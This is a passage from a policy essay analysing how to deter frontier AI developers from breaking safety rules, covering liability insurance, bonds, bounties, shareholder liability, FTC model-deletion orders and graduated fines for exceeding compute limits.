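Compulsory insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions if the insurer can't observe them. The premium then stays the same whatever the developer does, and the insurer pays for any accident. Without insurance, the developer would risk losing its own $2 billion. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell 2005) adds that, under partial insurance, paying the premium also weakens the incentive because it leaves the developer with less to lose.

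Insurers can inspect an oil well and compare it with thousands of others, but they have no comparable record of catastrophic AI accidents. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers could price such a risk, and note that insurers usually insist on a cap. Weil would accept that a developer could not deploy its system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover the risk or raised enough capital to cover it alone. Insurance companies, rather than a legislature, could then in effect ban the most capable models.

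Insurance is also poorly suited to deliberate violations. If an insurer paid a company's fines, the fines would no longer deter the company, and courts may refuse to enforce contracts that protect deliberate wrongdoing.

A cash bond keeps the company's own money at stake. The company deposits money before it begins and loses it if it breaks the rule or causes the harm. This also solves the problem of late payment, since the government already holds the cash. But if capital costs 10 percent a year, a $100 billion bond costs $10 billion a year, ten times the expected harm from the release. A bond that large would exclude developers whose work is worth far more than the risk it creates. Shavell showed that, for this reason, the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm.

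A bond that is too low has little effect, as the abandoned oil wells show. Bonds seem better suited to securing ordinary fines than to covering catastrophes. A $5 billion deposit would cost a large developer about $500 million a year, and would prevent a young laboratory from spending its investors' money and then claiming it can't pay a fine.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments already insure some risks that private companies won't. Trout proposes that the US government do the same for AI disasters. Anyone training a model above a compute threshold would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. If a run had a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, the fee would be $1 billion. The developer would pay before training, so the fee would affect its decision even if a later disaster left nobody able to sue.

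The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, it would ask the experts what they believe and what they expect others to answer, and would pay more for answers that are more common than the experts predicted. Developers would still want to understate the danger of their own models, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. The revenue would help pay for safety research.

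The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of American nuclear operators and requires them to insure up to the limit. Weil objects that this approach secures compensation for victims but weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. The weaker incentive was tolerable for nuclear power because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for a very capable AI system.

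Trout answers that the government already insures developers for free, because it can't credibly refuse to help the victims of a major disaster or to rescue a critical industry. A fee based on risk would at least make developers pay for that cover. The old nuclear fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so they gave operators no reason to run it more safely. An AI fee that depended only on computing power would have the same flaw, so the survey would have to distinguish between careful and careless developers.

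The fee could also become too high to pay. For a 1 percent chance of a disaster on the scale of the pandemic, the fee would be $160 billion, more than any laboratory is likely to spend on one training run, so the scheme would prohibit the run. That is the correct result if the experts' risk estimate is right, but a modest error could stop a useful project or let a reckless one proceed.

### Bounties backed by insurance

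The economist Robin Hanson has proposed fine-insured bounties, which would guarantee payment and improve detection. Everyone subject to a rule would need an insurer that promises to pay any fine, and anyone who proved a violation would receive part of the fine as a bounty. Because insurers would stand to lose the money, they would have a reason to inspect their clients and refuse to cover those they don't trust.

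Bounties for employees who report violations could greatly raise the sanction probability. Suppose that, for the illegal training run, informants with documents raised the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.9 and the chance of proof from 0.7 to 0.9. Suppose also that they could bring cases themselves, raising the chance of prosecution from 0.5 to 0.9. The sanction probability would then rise from 0.19 to about 0.66, and the fine needed to deter the run would fall from $529 billion to about $152 billion. It would still be hard to find an insurer willing to guarantee that amount.

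Extinction Bounties, a website that applies Hanson's idea to AI, shows how large the fines can get. It values a human life at $10 million, roughly as American agencies do, and assumes a world population of 8.2 billion. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone then does $82 billion of expected harm, before any adjustment for violators who aren't caught.

The site concedes that no person or company could pay such fines, but argues that much smaller fines on individuals would suffice. Few talented researchers would build a prohibited model if each faced a fine of $1 million for every day of work, because they have many other well-paid options. For a team of 300 people, the fines would total $27 billion over a 90-day training run. Personal liability for executives, which some laws already impose, relies on similar reasoning.

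This point is persuasive for most employees but weaker for a founder who expects to win the race. An employer might also promise to repay its researchers' fines, so the law would have to void such promises. Large bounties could also lead an informant to invent evidence or encourage the violation that earns the reward. Making failed accusers pay the defendant's legal costs would discourage this, but it would also deter some honest employees whose evidence is incomplete.

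### Ending limited liability for accidents

The most direct remedy is to let victims collect from shareholders. The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed this in 1991 for harm to people who had no contract with the company. Lenders can protect themselves by charging higher interest, but a stranger injured in an accident did not agree to the risk.

Under their proposal, shareholders would owe the unpaid damages in proportion to their shares. In the $100 billion disaster, the company would pay $2 billion and its shareholders would owe the other $98 billion, so an investor with 1 percent of the shares would owe $980 million. A 1 percent chance of the disaster would cost the shareholders as a group $980 million on average, nearly half of what their company is worth. They would want its managers to take the $100 million precaution that halves the risk, since it would save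 them $490 million on average.

Critics reply that such a rule would frighten away ordinary investors and be nearly impossible to enforce against thousands of them. Proportional liability would partly address these concerns, because no shareholder would have to pay a bankrupt shareholder's portion, and a small investor in a large company would rarely owe much. California made shareholders liable this way until 1931, and its companies still found investors.

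Evasion is a harder problem, because shareholders could sell when they first heard of an accident. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore suggested holding liable whoever owned the shares when managers first learned that claims would probably exceed the company's assets. But risky shares could move in advance to foreign funds or to shell companies with no other assets. Frontier laboratories may be easier cases than most, because much of their money comes from a few large investors that a court can find. Alphabet, for instance, owns part of Anthropic and would owe its share of any damages that Anthropic couldn't pay.

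## Taking away the gain by ordering models deleted

A developer that can't pay its fines still has the model it built by breaking a rule. Disgorgement is a sanction that takes away what the violator gained, regardless of how much harm the violation did. Courts usually order the violator to pay money, but a regulator can also order a company to delete a model built through a violation, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

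Regulators like deletion orders because they don't have to estimate the harm from a disaster that may never have happened. The penalty also grows with the value of winning the race. If that value doubles, the developer loses a model worth twice as much, while a fine capped at $1 million stays the same.

### Why taking back the gain is not enough

Suppose a regulator takes away exactly G, the gain from the violation, whenever it punishes a violator. The violator keeps G with probability 1 − p and otherwise ends up where it would have been by complying. On average it still gains

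(1 − p) × G

which is positive whenever p, the sanction probability, is below 1. Disgorgement alone therefore never deters a risk-neutral firm. *Position* (2026), a paper on unlawfully acquired training data, compares it to a rule that makes a thief return an item only if caught. For the illegal training run worth $100 billion, with p at 0.19, the developer would still expect to keep $81 billion.

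Adding a fine can close the gap. The fine must exceed G × (1 − p) ÷ p, which is exactly G less than the fine needed without disgorgement. At p = 0.5, the fine for the training run falls from $200 billion to $100 billion. At p = 0.189, the unrounded estimate for such a run, it falls only from $529 billion to $429 billion.

A penalty equal to the violator's gain also fails to deter if the court underestimates that gain even slightly. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, compared such penalties with penalties equal to the victim's harm. If an act brings in $1,000 and a court values the gain at $950, the violator makes $50 by going ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. Under a harm-based penalty, a court could greatly underestimate the $200,000 harm and the violator would still lose money.

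They illustrated the difference with a million imaginary people, each of whom can commit an act whose gain and harm are both between $1 and $100. If courts measure both perfectly and punish only acts whose harm exceeds their gain, gain-based and harm-based penalties work equally well. With errors of up to $1 in each measurement, social welfare (total gains minus total harms) falls by 32 percent under gain-based penalties and by less than 1 percent under harm-based ones. Even when errors about harm reach $25, harm-based penalties reduce welfare by only 4 percent.

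The case for harm-based penalties is weaker for AI. If violators can predict the court's mistakes, Polinsky and Shavell's proof favours these penalties only when errors about harm are small enough, and estimates of the harm from an AI disaster could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. But another of their examples counts against disgorgement. In it, an act brings in $100 and has a 50 percent chance of causing $500 of harm. If courts take back the gain only when harm occurs, the violator expects to lose $50 and goes ahead. A harm-based penalty has an expected value of $250 and deters the act. An AI regulator that takes back the gain only after an accident would likewise deter too little.

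Polinsky and Shavell suggest charging the gain plus a margin large enough to cover errors in measuring it. For the training run, the margin would also have to make up for violators who escape the penalty. At p = 0.19, it would be more than four times the gain.

Ordering a model deleted avoids some of the measurement problem, because it doesn't require knowing what the model is worth. The developer can also lose more than it gained, since it loses the money and time it spent on training. Whether deletion deters depends on the size of that extra loss and on how much of the gain the developer keeps.

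### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, has used algorithmic disgorgement more than any other regulator. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) counts at least ten cases since 2019. The table shows the best-known cases and two recent orders that did not mention models.

| Date | Company | What it had to delete | Other terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
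| November 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Facebook users' data and any algorithms derived from it | name everyone it had shared the data with |
| May 2021 | Everalbum | models trained on users' photos | get consent before training face recognition on users' data |
| March 2022 | WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo | children's data and algorithms derived from it | $1.5 million penalty |
| December 2023 | Rite Aid | photos and algorithms derived from them | five-year ban on facial recognition in its stores |
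| January 2026 | General Motors | drivers' data and data derived from it | five-year ban on giving the data to credit-reporting agencies |
| March 2026 | OkCupid and Match | nothing | no fine |

Before these orders, companies could usually keep what they had built. The law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges (2021) notes that the FTC let Google and YouTube keep algorithms trained on data they had allegedly collected unlawfully from children. An FTC commissioner quoted by Gesser, Rubin and Gressel called the Everalbum order "an important course correction".

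Model deletion became more useful to the FTC in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not obtain money under the provision it had used for disgorgement. *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (Privacy Security Academy, 2026) reports that the agency then signalled it would rely more on deletion.

The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica gave the consultancy ten days to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from it. But the consultancy had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint, according to the Benton Institute.

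Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and trained face-recognition models on its users' pictures. Its settlement with the FTC, the *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, required it to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with those users' biometric data within 90 days. By the time of the settlement, the app had closed and the company was selling face recognition under the name Paravision. The company said it had already replaced the product covered by the order with a newer model that used none of the Ever photos.

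The FTC ordered WW and Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children, to destroy any algorithms built from data collected without parents' permission. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the use of models was not the real issue in that case. Locke Lord (2024) reports that orders against Edmodo, an education company, and Ring, Amazon's security camera business, followed in 2023. The Ring order covered algorithms derived from videos the company had unlawfully reviewed, according to CyberScoop.

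The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that falsely identified customers as shoplifters. The FTC ordered it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same. Lee observes that those algorithms may not have included the algorithm that made the false matches, which Rite Aid had obtained from another company. Rite Aid, too, was bankrupt at the time.

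None of these cases shows whether losing a model would deter a thriving company. Two of the companies were bankrupt, a third had a replacement, and the complaint against a fourth was not about models.

The FTC has become more reluctant to order deletion. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company that sells AI writing tools, partly because the order burdened innovation (Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025)). The FTC's *Decision and Order* against General Motors covers data that algorithms generate from drivers' information, but does not mention models. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) required no deletion from OkCupid, a dating site that had given nearly three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai. On the day of that settlement, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador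 called deletion one of "the more extreme measures", but added that all options remained open (Hughes and Whitford's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026)).

No American regulator or court appears to have ordered a company to delete a large general-purpose model. Such an order is harder to rule out elsewhere, but neither of the closest known foreign cases involved one. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored customers' finances. That November a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had unlawfully stored song lyrics in its models and ordered it to stop, but not to delete the models. Anthropic kept its models when it settled with authors over pirated books.

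According to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), the US government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models restricted access to them but did not require their deletion.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a model removes its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, but the developer keeps most of what it learned. Its staff still know which designs worked, which data helped and which experiments failed, so they can build a similar model faster. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work rather than the final training of released models. If that is typical, a deletion order destroys the smaller part of the investment.

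The developer also keeps the revenue it has already earned, unless the order also requires it to surrender that money. In the earlier example, the developer gained $600 million in immediate sales by releasing a model a month early, and deleting the model a year later would recover none of it.

Before deleting a model, a developer might also transfer its abilities to another one, either by using it to generate synthetic training examples or by training a smaller model to imitate its answers (distillation). The words "in whole or in part" in the Everalbum order could cover the new model, since it derives partly from the original data. Proving the connection is harder, especially if the developer mixed the old model's outputs with data from many other sources.

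An order to the developer cannot remove published weights from circulation, because other people have copies. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody knows how the FTC would treat a company that had openly released a model it was later told to delete. Publication does not preserve the developer's lead, since rivals can use the same weights, and the developer may be the only company that has to stop using them. A deletion order could therefore remove the developer's competitive gain from a published model without reducing the danger the model poses to the public.

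### Deletion, retraining and unlearning

A regulator can also order a developer to remove the effects of a violation from a model without destroying it. The most reliable method is retraining the model from scratch without the unlawful data. The developer pays for the computing twice and loses time, but ends up with a lawful product.

Machine unlearning is a much cheaper alternative that adjusts the existing weights to make the model behave as though it had never seen the data, but it often hides knowledge instead of removing it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several unlearning methods by retraining the altered models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models recovered 88 percent of their earlier accuracy on the rest.

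*AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes a method that a developer must set up before training. The developer divides its data into parts, trains a separate sub-model on each and averages their answers. If one part turns out to be unlawful, the developer drops the sub-model trained on it. This is a problem for frontier developers because many small models trained on separate data are usually less capable than one large model trained on all of it.

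All of this concerns unlawful data. A developer that exceeds a compute limit may have used only lawful data, so there is no specific data for the model to unlearn. The violation is the amount of training, and the remedy is to delete the model or replace it with one trained within the limit.

### Checking that a model is gone

Copying a model is easy. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An outsider who finds no copy on a company's main servers therefore has little evidence that the company has deleted the model.

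The FTC relies mainly on sworn statements. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury, and Mintz (2024) reports that it did so in January 2022. Mintz takes this as evidence that FTC orders have led companies to destroy algorithms, although it shows only that Everalbum swore it had done so. The agency had agreed to publish the compliance report after a privacy group requested it (World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*).

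A false statement is still risky, because the person who signs it could go to prison and other employees may know the truth. The Everalbum order also lets the FTC interview staff, demand records within ten days and pose as a customer. A regulator of frontier models could go further by inspecting storage systems, requiring logs of every copy and examining how the developer trained its next model. *AI Model Disgorgement* distinguishes this kind of structural evidence, which comes from how the developer organises its training, from empirical tests of a model's behaviour. Such tests might show that a new model imitates the deleted one, but a developer could train away the obvious similarities.

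Perez argues that an agency that keeps supervising a company can make these checks better than a court that issues a single order. Even an honest company might not delete its model for years if the order, like Everalbum's, lets it keep material that it must preserve as evidence for other lawsuits. Frontier developers face many such lawsuits.

### The price of losing a frontier model

Nobody has published an estimate of what a deletion order would cost a frontier developer, so the figures below rest on assumptions. The developer is the one in the earlier example, with a 30 percent chance of winning $2 trillion, and has Anthropic's annual sales of about $81 billion and gross margin of 44 percent. The order arrives soon after release, and the developer needs three months to train a lawful replacement.

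| Loss compared with complying | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | a replacement training run costs $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Interrupted sales | a third of sales disappear for three months | $3.0 billion |
| Customers who don't return | a tenth of sales disappear for a further year | $3.6 billion |
| Lost time in the race | the chance of winning falls from 30 to 22 percent | $160 billion |

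The total is about $169 billion, almost all of it from the three months of delay. The fall in the chance of winning comes from the same toy model that valued a seven-week lead at $100 billion. The order also takes back that $100 billion, so getting caught costs the developer about $269 billion altogether.

The order therefore deters the violation if p is above 0.37 (100 ÷ 269). It would work at p = 0.5 but not at 0.19, the estimate for an illegal training run. The order is still a far stronger deterrent than any fine now available, since even the EU's cap for Alphabet is about $15 billion.

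The result depends little on the size of the prize, because the loss from deletion, unlike a fixed fine, rises and falls with the stakes of the race. If second place is worth $1.5 trillion, the gain from the violation falls to $25 billion and the loss from deletion to about $49 billion, so the order deters at any p above 0.34.

A developer that expects a deletion order can prepare for it. If it has spare chips, it could spend $2 billion training a lawful model as a reserve. When the order comes, it switches its customers to the reserve and loses little more than the original gain, which brings back the (1 − p) × G problem. Paravision's replacement model had a similar effect, whatever the company's reasons for building it.

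### When the order comes too late

The same order is much weaker six months after release. Suppose the developer has been using the illegal model to write code and training data for its successor, and losing the model delays the successor by seven weeks. That delay cancels the seven weeks gained from the violation and puts the developer back where it would have been if it had complied. If it still loses $6.6 billion from interrupted and lost sales, the order deters the violation only if p exceeds 0.94.

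After 14 months, the successor is on sale and nobody uses the old model. Deleting it costs the developer nothing, so the violation is worth the full $100 billion even if the regulator catches every violator.

Clarifai's deletion came later than that. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos it received in 2014, and then said it had deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai had not been accused of wrongdoing and did not say how long it had used the models. Twelve years is a long time in face recognition, so the photos had probably lost most of their commercial value.

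A regulator could respond to a late case by ordering the developer to delete every descendant of the illegal model. This would restore the deterrent in theory, but it might mean destroying everything the company sells. Judges would be reluctant to do that, which lowers p.

### Objections and narrower remedies

Deletion can be far out of proportion to the violation. A clause covering any model built "in part" from unlawful data applies equally to a model trained entirely on stolen photos and to one that used a single stolen photo among billions. Lee adds that it is worth comparing the company's model with one it could have built lawfully, as well as with having no model. If the lawful model would have been nearly the same, the company gained little from the violation, and deletion takes away far more than that gain.

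Lee also argues that the remedy often burdens innocent people while doing little harm to the wrongdoer. Other companies build products on frontier models, and a hospital or software firm could lose a service it depends on because of a violation it knew nothing about. Perez notes that Anthropic had given Claude Mythos 5 to organisations defending computer networks and critical infrastructure. Deleting such a model could make the public less safe, even if its developer had broken a safety rule.

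Deleting a model destroys something useful, whereas a fine only transfers money. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), which examines copyright claims against AI companies, calls deletion "an exceptionally harsh remedy" because it wastes all the computing used in training. The paper notes that American copyright law could nevertheless let courts order the destruction of a model that can produce infringing copies, and perhaps of other parts of the service.

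These objections are strongest for minor data violations. They are weaker when a developer has trained a model above a safety limit, because the law is meant to prevent such a model from existing.

Lee proposes a wider choice of remedies, selected based on how well each addresses the harm and whom else it affects. For example, a regulator could combine a money penalty with retraining and let existing customers use the old model until the replacement is ready. That would spare the customers but also shorten the interruption that makes deletion costly to the developer.

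Temporarily banning a developer from using the model could have much the same effect on the race as deletion, without destroying the model. In the example, the violation put the developer seven weeks ahead and deletion would leave it 13 weeks behind, so a 20-week ban would have the same effect. The ban would have to cover internal use, since a developer that could still use the model for research would lose some sales but little of its lead. An outside custodian could hold the weights during the ban, though the regulator would still have to find any hidden copies.

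## Graduated penalties for exceeding compute limits

A company can exceed a limit on training compute by a tenth or by a factor of a hundred. If both violations carry the same penalty, a company that has decided to exceed the limit has no reason to stop at a tenth.

### Marginal deterrence

Marginal deterrence is the incentive, created by rising penalties, to commit a smaller violation instead of a larger one. The idea is old, but its best-known modern statement is *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970), a reply to Becker's case for very high fines. Stigler pointed out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. Expected penalties must therefore rise with expected gains, so that a larger offence never leaves the offender better off than a smaller one.

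Suppose that training a model at twice the legal limit would gain a developer $1 billion, and training at ten times the limit $5 billion. The probability of a sanction, p, is 0.5 in both cases. The table shows the developer's average gain under different fines, after subtracting the expected penalty.

| Fine at twice the limit | Fine at ten times | Net gain at twice | Net gain at ten times | Result |
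| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 billion | $3 billion | −$0.5 billion | $3.5 billion | trains at ten times |
| $2.5 billion | $11 billion | −$0.25 billion | −$0.5 billion | complies |
| $2.5 billion | $9 billion | −$0.25 billion | $0.5 billion | trains at ten times |
| $1 billion | $9 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | gains nothing by going beyond twice |

The flat fine of $3 billion deters the small breach but not the large one. Fines of $2.5 billion and $11 billion deter both.

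The last two rows assume that no fine can exceed $9 billion. The large breach then nets $0.5 billion, so a developer facing a $2.5 billion fine for the small breach will commit the large one instead. To prevent the large breach, the regulator must cut the fine for the small one to $1 billion or less, which leaves small breaches profitable.

In general, the gap between the two fines must be at least the gap between the two gains divided by p. Here that is $4 billion ÷ 0.5, or $8 billion. If fines are capped below $8 billion, the developer will train at ten times the limit even if training at twice the limit carries no fine. The EU's cap for a developer with $50 billion in turnover is $1.5 billion, so graduated fines under that cap would not deter the larger run when the gains are this size. At p = 0.19, the earlier estimate for an illegal training run, the gap between the fines would have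 to be $21 billion.

Setting only two fines also leaves a loophole, because a developer can choose a training run just below the size that triggers the larger fine. Suppose each multiple of the limit is worth $0.5 billion to the developer, and the $11 billion fine starts at ten times the limit. A developer that trains at nine times the limit gains $4.5 billion, risks only the $2.5 billion fine and comes out $3.25 billion ahead on average. To prevent this, the fine has to rise by a little over $1 billion with each multiple.

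### The cost of leniency

Cutting the fine for small breaches tempts companies that would otherwise have complied. Suppose four other developers would gain $1 billion by training at twice the limit but only $4 billion at ten times, perhaps because they have fewer customers. With fines of $2.5 billion and $9 billion, all four comply. If the regulator cuts the smaller fine to just under $1 billion to move the first developer from a tenfold breach to a twofold one, all five train at twice the limit. This replaces one tenfold breach with five twofold ones, which makes sense only if a tenfold breach is more than five times as harmful as a twofold one.

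Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied this trade-off for activities that authorities monitor equally closely at every level. They concluded that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. A regulator of AI training could apply this by ignoring developers who exceed the limit by a few percent.

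### Duties and prohibitions

Most compute thresholds in current law trigger duties for developers rather than limit training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, so its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26, and AEI describes them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

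The FRONTIER Act would apply the 10^26 threshold nationally. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Act's basic duties would begin on the day a developer crossed the threshold, regardless of its revenue.

True limits exist only in proposals, such as the licensing scheme in *Certified Safe*. The strictest are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval for runs above 10^22. Existing models could be trained further, with up to 10^23 additional operations. The ban would start at a hundredth of the state laws' threshold, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, was trained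 with three times as much compute as the ban would allow.

| Threshold | Text | Effect of crossing it | Maximum penalty or response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | duties | $1 million per violation, depending on severity |
| 10^26 | FRONTIER Act, July text | duties | $1 million per violation per day |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | duties | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
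| 10^24 | MIRI draft treaty | prohibition | diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, then stronger measures |
| 10^22 | MIRI draft treaty | approval and monitoring | the same |

None of the fines in the table rises with compute, so a developer that neglects its duties faces the same maximum fine whether its model used 1.1 times the threshold or 100 times. This matters less for duties than it would for a ban, because under duties, training a larger model breaks no rule. Marginal deterrence here requires only that the penalty be larger for neglecting an important duty than for neglecting a trivial one. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives roughly meets this requirement, because its daily penalties are lowest for failing to register and highest for defying an emergency order.

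The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would bind governments, and each government would have to set its own penalties for companies. The response to a country that broke the rules could vary with what the country was doing, but the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. They want cautious limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Larger runs are still more likely to be dangerous, and if every breach is presumed to be the worst kind, a developer that has slightly exceeded the limit has little reason to stop there.

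### Training just below the line

Companies will probably train right up to any numerical limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, capped cruisers at 10,000 tons. The major navies then built many cruisers of almost exactly that size, and some secretly exceeded the limit.

A ban on exceeding a compute limit allows models at 99 percent of the limit, so developers that cluster there are complying. But when a law imposes duties on models above a compute threshold, a developer can avoid them by using slightly less compute for a model that is about as risky. The EU AI Act addresses this by letting the Commission impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

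A developer that aims for 99 percent of the limit may also exceed it by accident. Companies estimate training compute from the sizes of the model and its dataset, or from the number of chips and the hours they ran. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. A fine that starts low just above the limit and then rises steeply is lenient towards honest mistakes but still punishes large breaches heavily.

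Arms control offers a precedent for this kind of tolerance. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Because neither could predict a test's exact yield, they also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

### Splitting a run

Developers can also stay under a limit by dividing training into several smaller runs. The California law and the FRONTIER Act make this harder by counting the compute used in later fine-tuning toward the original run's total.

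The MIRI treaty's limits apply to each run separately, so a developer might try to improve an older model with ten successive runs of just under 10^23 operations. Inspectors would know about each run in advance, because it would need their approval. Runs below 10^22 operations need no approval, but the treaty would require all clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in monitored facilities, and would forbid dispersing chips to evade that rule. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. The draft also prevents developers from lowering their count by using less precise arithmetic, because it counts operations in two ways and applies the higher total.

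Splitting a large run into smaller ones is less attractive when each smaller run is also illegal. If each breach has a 50 percent chance of being fined (p = 0.5), a developer that commits five has a 97 percent chance of being fined for at least one. Stigler observed that this pushes offenders towards rare, large offences, which is another reason for fines to rise with the size of a breach.

### Limits that become outdated

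Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 about two years from now, so a ban with a fixed compute limit would allow steadily more capable models.

A fixed scale of fines would also become too lenient. After two years, a run at twice the limit would produce a model as capable as one that originally needed 18 times the limit, but the developer would still pay only the fine set for twice the limit. Progress can come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven.

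As chips get cheaper, laws that impose duties above a fixed compute threshold eventually cover ordinary companies as well as the frontier developers they were meant for. The draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October used a threshold of 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

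Regulators therefore need to be able to move a threshold in either direction. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would only let them raise it. That protects small companies, but it doesn't protect the public if a model below the threshold becomes dangerous. The EU AI Act allows changes in both directions. Under the MIRI treaty, the head of its technical body could change a limit immediately for 30 days in an emergency, but the United States and China would both have to agree for the change to last longer.

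### Larger runs are easier to find

The worked example gives both breaches the same sanction probability, but a large run is harder to hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, and that sites with more than 100,000 are very hard to conceal. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about a month. A cluster of 1,000 could exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 in the same time, and agencies might never notice it, but it would need about eight years to reach 10^26.

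If large breaches are much easier to detect, a flat fine can deter both large and small ones. Suppose p is 0.3 for the twofold breach and 0.6 for the tenfold one, and the regulator imposes the maximum of $9 billion for either. The expected penalties are $2.7 billion and $5.4 billion, which exceed the gains of $1 billion and $5 billion.

*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (Shavell, 1992) also concludes that steeper penalties for worse acts encourage people who can't be deterred altogether to do something less harmful, provided that every act is equally likely to be caught. If the authorities can instead target particular acts, the best penalties are the same for every act. A regulator with a low cap on fines might therefore do better to look harder for the largest runs than to reduce the fine for small ones. This works less well if a developer can spread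 a large run across many small sites.

### Discounts for self-reporting

A developer usually knows that it has exceeded a limit before the regulator does. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that a regulator can encourage violators to come forward without weakening deterrence. A developer that reports its own violation pays a fine that is certain but slightly lower than the expected penalty for staying silent.

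In the original example, the fine for a twofold breach is $2.5 billion and p is 0.5, so a company that doesn't report its breach pays $1.25 billion on average. If a company that reports itself pays $1.2 billion, reporting is cheaper, but the breach still costs more than the $1 billion it brings in. The regulator saves the expense of finding companies that report themselves, and those companies avoid the risk of a much larger fine.

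Self-reporting can't make up for weak enforcement. If a developer that stays silent about a tenfold breach has a 19% chance of an $11 billion fine, its expected penalty is only $2.1 billion. It would report only if reporting cost less than this, so it would still keep at least $2.9 billion of its $5 billion gain. Self-reporting strengthens deterrence only if the regulator uses the money it saves to catch more of the developers that stay silent.

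The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar policy for polluters. A company that reports a violation within 21 days of discovering it, and meets several other conditions, can avoid the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the offence. The agency can still take back what the company gained. The equivalent for an illegal training run would be to waive the fine but delete the model or ban its use. Otherwise, a developer could use the model for several months to build a successor, then report the violation to avoid the fine.

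Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the MIRI treaty guarantees a smaller penalty to violators who report themselves. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for reporting safety incidents. The treaty would require a government that discovers an illegal run to report and halt it, and the run could resume only with the technical body's approval.

### Penalties for concealment

Companies have less reason to report themselves if hiding a breach adds little to the penalty. As with the skipped report that hid an illegal training run, the penalty for concealment must offset the drop in the expected fine. If falsified computer logs reduced p for the tenfold breach from 0.5 to 0.3, the law would need to add about $7.3 billion to the $11 billion fine.

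The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no such surcharge for false registration. A developer that submits false information owes the same $10,000 a day as one that never registers. Other federal law partly fills this gap, because knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Prison sentences for people who falsify records are especially useful where a company has already reached the maximum fine or can't pay more.

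Fines that rise with the size of a breach also give developers a reason to destroy evidence of its size. A regulator could respond by assuming that, during any period without logs, the developer performed the largest run its hardware allowed. For 10,000 H100s with no records for a month, that would be about 10^25 operations. This would be harsh on a company that lost its logs by accident, so the company should be able to use other evidence, such as electricity bills, to show that it used less compute.

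### Stopping a run that has begun

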